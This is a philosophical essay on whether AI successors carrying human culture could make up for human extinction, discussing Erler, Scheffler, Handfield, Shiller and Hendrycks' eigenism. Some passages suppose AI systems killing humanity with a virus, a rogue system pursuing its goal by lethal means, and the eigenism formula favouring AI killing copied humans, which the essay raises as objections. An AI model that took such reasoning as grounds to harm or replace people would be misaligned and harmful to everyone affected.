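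Many people think more is at stake in extinction than the deaths it involves. As Mogensen points out, billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference seems to be that others will survive them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides the possible positions into three. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad. On further-loss views, it is also bad that there are no more humans. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no more humans. Continuity matters most to people who hold a further-loss view, since they think extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths.

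### Four futures

Suppose ten billion people are alive in 2200. In *extinction*, a virus kills them all within a year, leaving no successors. In *violent replacement*, AI systems that have absorbed our languages, sciences and music release the same virus, then keep studying our history and finish refilling the Aral Sea. In the *handover*, people bring up artificial heirs alongside fewer and fewer children, and centuries later the last human dies peacefully in old age. In *cultural change*, humans thrive for another three thousand years but forget our languages, religions and plans.

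| Future | People alive in 2200 | Their projects and culture | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All die early | Lost | Lost, unless intelligent life evolves again |
| Violent replacement | All die early | Much survives | Depends on whether the successors are conscious and live well |
| Handover | Nobody has to die early | Much survives | Depends on whether the successors are conscious and live well |
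| Cultural change | Nobody has to die early | Most of it fades | Human lives continue and may be very good |

If the victims of the virus would otherwise have lived another forty years on average, they lose 400 billion years of life in total, as many in violent replacement as in extinction. A woman who dies at 35 does not regain any of her lost years if a machine later loves the same novels she did.

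Continuity between civilizations therefore doesn't save any living person. Only psychological links between individuals, as in the person-to-person reading, could do that. Suppose the AI systems scanned everybody's brain before releasing the virus, and ten billion uploads woke up afterwards. If uploading works and the uploads are conscious, Parfit would have to say that the victims kept most of what matters in survival, although the AI systems had done them an appalling wrong. This would be equally true if the machines had burned every book, because the survival of people and the survival of their civilization are independent.

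McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that persons are not replaceable, meaning that creating one person can't make up for killing another. If he is right, no number of happy AI successors would make up for killing humans, however much the successors inherited from them. Peter Singer also held that persons are not replaceable, though he thought that creating one animal can offset killing another if the animals are not self-conscious. He defended the claim about persons by treating an unsatisfied preference as a debt. On this view, creating a new person and satisfying her preferences only cancels debts that her creation incurred, so it can't make up for frustrating someone else's preferences. McMahan rejects this defence and argues for the same conclusion on other grounds.

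The handover avoids this problem only if people really choose it. Suppose 99% of ten billion people stop having children, while the other hundred million continue and grow by 1% a year. The population would be back to ten billion in about 460 years. If everyone remained free to have children, a handover would probably lead to humans and machines living side by side, unless almost nobody wanted human descendants. Anyone determined that humans should die out would have to stop people from having children, which would be a serious loss to the living.

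### Successors as insurance

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça suggest preparing AI successors as insurance in case something like a pandemic or runaway climate change wipes us out, though they don't think replacement would be ideal. Alexandre Erler discusses their proposal in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024). The proposal fits the argument about replacement well because it compares extinction with successors to extinction without them, so people can accept it without preferring successors to a human future.

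Erler raises the worry that money spent on creating successors might be better spent on preventing extinction. He accepts that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for failure, since we cannot be certain of avoiding every catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of extinction this century is 2%, and that the same money could either halve that risk or guarantee successors if extinction happens. For preserving culture and the value of the future, successors are the better choice only if they would preserve more than half of what we would otherwise lose. Prevention is always better for the people who would die.

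The insurance might also fail if AI causes the catastrophe. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of friendly successors could already exist to resist a rogue superintelligence. Erler answers that if the network were strong enough to protect itself, we would expect it to be able to protect us too. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue system might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler doubts this because, in the usual scenarios, such a system is an unconscious tool that uses perverse means to pursue a goal we gave it. It might, for example, infect everyone with cancer to find a cure sooner.

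That system would have links to us, because it would have learned medicine from human doctors and would have an aim that humans had held for centuries. If it found the cure, it would have carried out a human intention after killing everyone the cure was for. This is a good reason to consider what the links are to, and not only how many there are.

### Surviving without consciousness

Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that successors could be psychologically continuous with us without being conscious. Erler thinks this may sound strange but is coherent. He argues that if functionalists are right about mental states, and if psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person over time, people alive now could survive as unconscious machines and so, paradoxically, survive human extinction. They might even benefit, if some goods, such as knowledge, virtue or the satisfaction of desires,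 don't depend on experience.

Erler does not find these assumptions fully persuasive, and he doubts that such a life would be worth much even if they were true. Suppose doctors could extend your life by many years, but you would spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish an ambitious novel, though nobody would ever consciously read it. He thinks few of us would want this. The test seems fair, because unconscious years would only have to be worth having to pass it, even if they were worse than ordinary ones. Many authors would want their novel finished if it had conscious readers, but then the value would come from the readers.

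Similarly, unconscious machines that refilled the Aral Sea would do some good if fish returned to it. But a world containing only unconscious mathematicians and composers would have nobody to enjoy the theorems or the music. Erler concludes that Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal makes most sense as a case for creating conscious successors. If the people alive at the time could survive as some of those successors, humanity would disappear but its members would not. He calls this "benign" extinction, as opposed to the usual "malignant" kind. Even the handover in our four futures is not benign in his sense, because its last humans die rather than survive as successors.

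### What our projects need

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that everyone else will die thirty days after they do. He thinks many activities, such as cancer research, would then come to seem pointless. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that our own survival matters less to us than we tend to suppose, and humanity's survival matters more.

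Handfield, in *A good exit*, gives a simple model of the loss that Scheffler describes. If there will be *n* generations in all, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

where *pᵢ* stands for the private goods the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *sᵢ(n)* for the shared goods it gets from later generations who take part in its projects. Handfield adds that the later generations don't have to belong to our species, but their culture must be continuous with ours, so the same achievements by unrelated aliens would not count. He says that the model could also give more weight to closely related generations than to distant ones.

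Suppose the last human generation would get 60 units of private goods from full lives. It would get another 20 units of shared goods if human descendants carried on its projects, or 10 if AI successors did. Its wellbeing would then be 80 with human heirs, 70 with AI heirs and 60 with none. But if the AI heirs killed everyone halfway through their lives, private goods would fall to 30 and total wellbeing to 40. In this example, even people who care about their projects would be better off living full lives without heirs than being killed early by AI heirs who continued those projects.

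Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks that artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful by giving us a "collective afterlife", which he defines as human-like lives that continue after we die. Scheffler's thought experiment doesn't test this claim, because in it humanity has no successors of any kind. Whether Danaher is right probably depends on the project. A mathematician might be content for machines to prove the theorems she couldn't, but machines without bodies have no use for a cure for leukaemia or a better way of delivering babies.

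Handfield's model also shows why great cultural change is less of a loss than extinction. He remarks that if people gave up philosophy shortly after his death, it would threaten his projects much more than Plato's, because Plato's have already lasted more than two thousand years. Likewise, if our languages and plans fade over three thousand years, most of them will have lasted a long time.

Shared goods can also be negative. Handfield thinks our own lives may go worse if our descendants commit terrible injustices or destroy the art we leave them. What is good for us can also conflict with what is good overall. Suppose we could create AI successors who would faithfully complete our work but whose lives would be miserable. We would have a reason to create them for the sake of our projects, although it would be better overall if they never existed. The more we value continuity, the more tempted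 we will be to create them.

### Duties to the dead

Earlier generations also hoped that others would continue their work. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even if humanity unanimously chose to go extinct, this would wrong the people who gave up life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

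AI successors might sometimes be able to make past generations' sacrifices worthwhile in our place. During the siege of Leningrad, several botanists starved to death while guarding a collection of edible seeds, so that people could grow better crops after the war. Machines that don't eat could do nothing to further that purpose. Nadezhda Mandelstam, the widow of a poet who died in one of Stalin's camps, spent years keeping his banned poems memorized because it was dangerous to write them down. AI successors who loved the poems would continue her work, while a human civilization that had forgotten the poems would not.

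In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022), Finneron-Burns makes two objections to Kaczmarek and Beard. The first is that it is ambiguous what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. Farmers have already grown crops from the seeds the botanists saved, so perhaps the botanists' sacrifice is already worthwhile and we have no duty to keep making it more so. The second is that Kaczmarek and Beard's argument assumes without support that people benefit from coming into existence.

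A defender could reply that someone who makes a sacrifice for others entrusts them with a duty to get as much value from it as they can. But if existence is not a benefit, creating successors does not benefit them, so it could fulfill this duty only by preserving what the dead cared about. Continuity would then matter more than how many successors there were or how happy they were.

### Shiller's case for replacement

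Continuity plays no part in the best-known argument that we should choose to be replaced. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assumes that we will be able to create conscious artificial beings with any morally relevant traits we like, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our vices. They need not grow frail or cruel, or want things they cannot have. He also relies on the principle that if we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who will exist. Because resources are limited, he concludes that we should let our species die out and use those resources to create and sustain beings with better lives.

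Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with one that most people accept, that we should not do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. A policy that affects the distant future usually changes who is born, so it rarely makes any particular future person better or worse off than they would have been. Instead, we are usually choosing between different people with better or worse lives. He thinks it is therefore hard to explain why we must avoid the worse outcome but need not seek the better one.

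He imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with no killing, suicide or ban on having children, and says the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He says replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but does not say that refusing would be wrong.

Much of his article answers objections. If imperfection makes lives better, he argues, we could give our successors the right imperfections, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had them. We might improve human beings instead, but he thinks building better lives from scratch would be easier, and humans would still need a lot of land and food. He tells people who value the diversity humans add to the world that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that we could still keep a few small human communities.

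Shiller's principle applies only if we lose little by being replaced. If Scheffler and Handfield are right, one of our main losses would be that our projects end with us, and successors who knew nothing of those projects would not reduce that loss. His argument therefore depends on continuity more than he recognizes. Replacement by beings who inherited our projects could satisfy his condition even if replacement by equally happy strangers did not.

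### Humanity's own value, and our own kind

Frick thinks humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art might be, and not only for the happy lives it contains. On his view, the appropriate response is to want humanity to survive and flourish. A successor could then not fully make up for the loss of humanity, just as planting a healthier forest elsewhere would not make up for felling an old one that someone loves.

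Someone who loves an oak forest may go on loving it as the same forest while beeches slowly replace the oaks. Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's list of what is special about humanity, which includes language, reason, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a "sense of history". Machines might have all of these, but a sense of history requires a history, so machines that inherited ours would have more of what Frick values than equally clever machines without a past.

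Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to views that give humanity a value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He asks us to compare extinction with an endless future in which every life is just barely not worth living, then to improve one life at a time until all of them are just barely worth living. At some point in this series, it seems that humanity's extra value would make up for lives that are bad on balance. If that value is 100 units and welfare adds up to minus 90, the view implies that we should prefer this future to extinction. Defenders could say that the extra value counts only when welfare is positive, but Fanciullo thinks this restriction is arbitrary.

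The same objection applies to anyone who values continuity between humans and AI successors. A follower of Parfit has a partial answer, since Parfit thought the value of being connected to someone later depends on what that person is like. There may be nothing good about being continued by successors who would rather not exist. This explains why the extra value should depend on how well the successors live, but not exactly where in the series that value ends.

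A preference for our own kind is another reason to resist replacement. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that their part of the universe would go better without us because our faults are incurable. We could struggle to find a flaw in their reasoning and still refuse to cooperate. Williams thought the only question left would be whose side we were on. Some opponents of AI succession make a similar point about families. They would not let anyone sterilize their relatives to make room for kinder and cleverer strangers, and they don't think they need a theory of value to justify refusing.

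Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. That seems too quick, because we do not think parents are prejudiced for loving their own children most, as long as they accept that other parents may do the same. But the preference isn't justified just because it is natural. Many people also have a natural urge to hurt their rivals, and they are right to resist it.

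Sauchelli's question about whether an AI could be one of us suggests another reply. To prefer our own kind, we have to know what kind we are. If we are human organisms, no machine is one of us, but if we are minds, some conscious machines might be. Those machines would then have a claim on our loyalty, and an appeal to kinship would not count against them. People may still be right to feel closer to other humans, since families depend on shared lives and ancestry as well as on what kind of thing their members are. At most, kinship gives us a reason to prefer the future with cultural change to the handover.

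### Eigenism

One way to combine concern for welfare with concern for connectedness is to multiply them. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes this as an ethical theory for both humans and AI systems. It describes each agent as having a pattern, *u*, made up of such things as memories, relationships and values. An outcome is as good, from the agent's point of view, as the sum

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

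where *w(i)* is the wellbeing of each individual *i* and *c(i)* measures how much of the agent's pattern that individual carries. For an egoist, *c* would be 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. For a utilitarian, it would be the same for every conscious being. Hendrycks thinks the truth lies in between, and says that a community can have a pattern too.

He measures connectedness by dividing a pattern into pieces of information and sharing the credit for each piece equally among the individuals who carry it. A memory that only two friends share therefore counts for a lot, and knowledge of English grammar for almost nothing. He believes this avoids the conclusion that humans should be replaced by huge numbers of barely happy machines, because those machines would have little in common with us except general knowledge that countless others also have.

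For example, a community of four people might have a pattern with 100 units of information. All four share 40 units of knowledge, and each also has 15 units that nobody else has. Each person's connectedness is therefore (40/4 + 15)/100, or 0.25. If everyone's wellbeing is 8, the sum of their wellbeing weighted by connectedness is also 8.

If we now add twelve AI systems that carry only the common knowledge and have a wellbeing of 2, together they receive 0.3 of the connectedness, leaving 0.7 for the humans. The sum falls to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. Adding trillions more would bring it down to about 5.6. A utilitarian who simply added up wellbeing would think each new AI made things better.

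The result changes if the humans die out and happier AI systems inherit more than common knowledge. The table uses a hypothetical wellbeing of 10 for these systems.

| Share of the community's pattern that the AI systems carry | Sum after the humans have gone | Wellbeing needed to match the original sum of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 20 |
| 70% | 7 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 8 |

The weighting therefore counts against successors who inherit little and in favour of happy successors who inherit nearly everything, without favouring humans as such. The number of successors makes no difference. Hendrycks gives successors that are not sentient a connectedness of zero, so on his theory they would be worth nothing even if they had inherited everything.

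Hendrycks also adds up connected wellbeing over time, and human descendants lose links too. In the earlier invented model of fading, adding up the share of links kept in each future generation gives 4 for the human line and 8 for the AI line. With equal wellbeing and equally long generations, replacement would therefore score twice as high as human continuation under eigenism. But if a human generation lasts 28 years and an AI generation lasts one, the totals are 112 years and 8 years, and human continuation would score fourteen times as high.

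The more serious problem concerns people who are still alive. Suppose the twelve AI systems have learned everything in the community's pattern, so that each private piece of information is carried by one human and one AI system. The humans then have 0.4 of the connectedness and the AI systems have 0.6. If wellbeing is 8 for the humans and 10 for the AI systems, the weighted sum is 9.2. If the AI systems painlessly killed all four people, their share would rise to 1 and the sum to 10.

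Hendrycks does not endorse anything like this. He says agents have strong reasons not to harm persons, because everyone benefits from norms that restrain cruelty. He adds that AI systems that discard their partners will find it hard to get others to trust them. He also suggests an optional refinement that gives special protection to people whose information is irreplaceable, though this would not help four people whose knowledge had all been copied. His best reply is that a living being carries more of its own pattern than anyone else does, so no copy would be complete.

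That is true of each person's pattern but not of the community's, which he describes as a fabric of shared laws, civic memory, mutual trust and local history. Machines could learn much of that without having anybody's memories from the inside. By the formula, the community could then lose little while each member lost nearly everything.

When the formula describes an individual's concerns, it can favour AI for another reason. Hendrycks roughly estimates that a typical person has 0.085 of her connectedness with an only child, 0.070 with a close AI companion, if it is sentient, and about 0.007 with all the human strangers on Earth combined. A benefit to the AI companion would therefore matter to her about ten times as much as an equal benefit to every one of the eight billion strangers. He calls his estimates illustrative, and most people would probably see this result as a reason to change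 them, or to doubt that all our concern for others depends on how much of ourselves they carry.

### Whether human survival matters less than we think

The extreme claim is that, without a further fact, nobody has a reason for special concern about their own future. A similar claim might apply to humanity. Its survival consists only in births, deaths and the relations between people, so perhaps we have no reason to care specially whether it survives. We could still care about everyone who will exist, but human survival would matter less than we suppose, and so would replacement by AI.

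The extreme claim about humanity would not support the argument about continuity. If humanity's continuity has no value, preserving it can't count in successors' favour, and heirs who inherited everything from us would be no better than equally happy strangers. Someone who accepts the claim should judge the four futures only by the lives in them. Fanciullo thinks this view best explains why we should prevent extinction, and it is also compatible with Shiller's argument that better lives should replace ours.

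The parallel with persons is weaker than it looks, though, because most people who care about humanity's survival never believed that it involved a further fact, or expected to have humanity's experiences. They have just as much reason to care after learning that there is no such fact. Scheffler's thought experiment is disturbing because nobody is left to carry on what we value, and that is just as bad even if humanity is nothing over and above its members.

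The extreme claim is more plausible about the length of humanity's existence. Handfield compares a large population that lasts a short time with a small one that lasts much longer, where each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He quotes the philosopher James Lenman, who points out that our species, unlike a person, has no natural span, so it would not have died young if it disappeared tomorrow.

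Handfield also notes that the universe will not support life for ever, so extinction can only be delayed. Some generation must be last and leave its projects unfinished, but he argues that any generation that would otherwise be last benefits if others come after it. If AI successors came to care about what they had inherited from us and what they had added to it, the same would be true of them.
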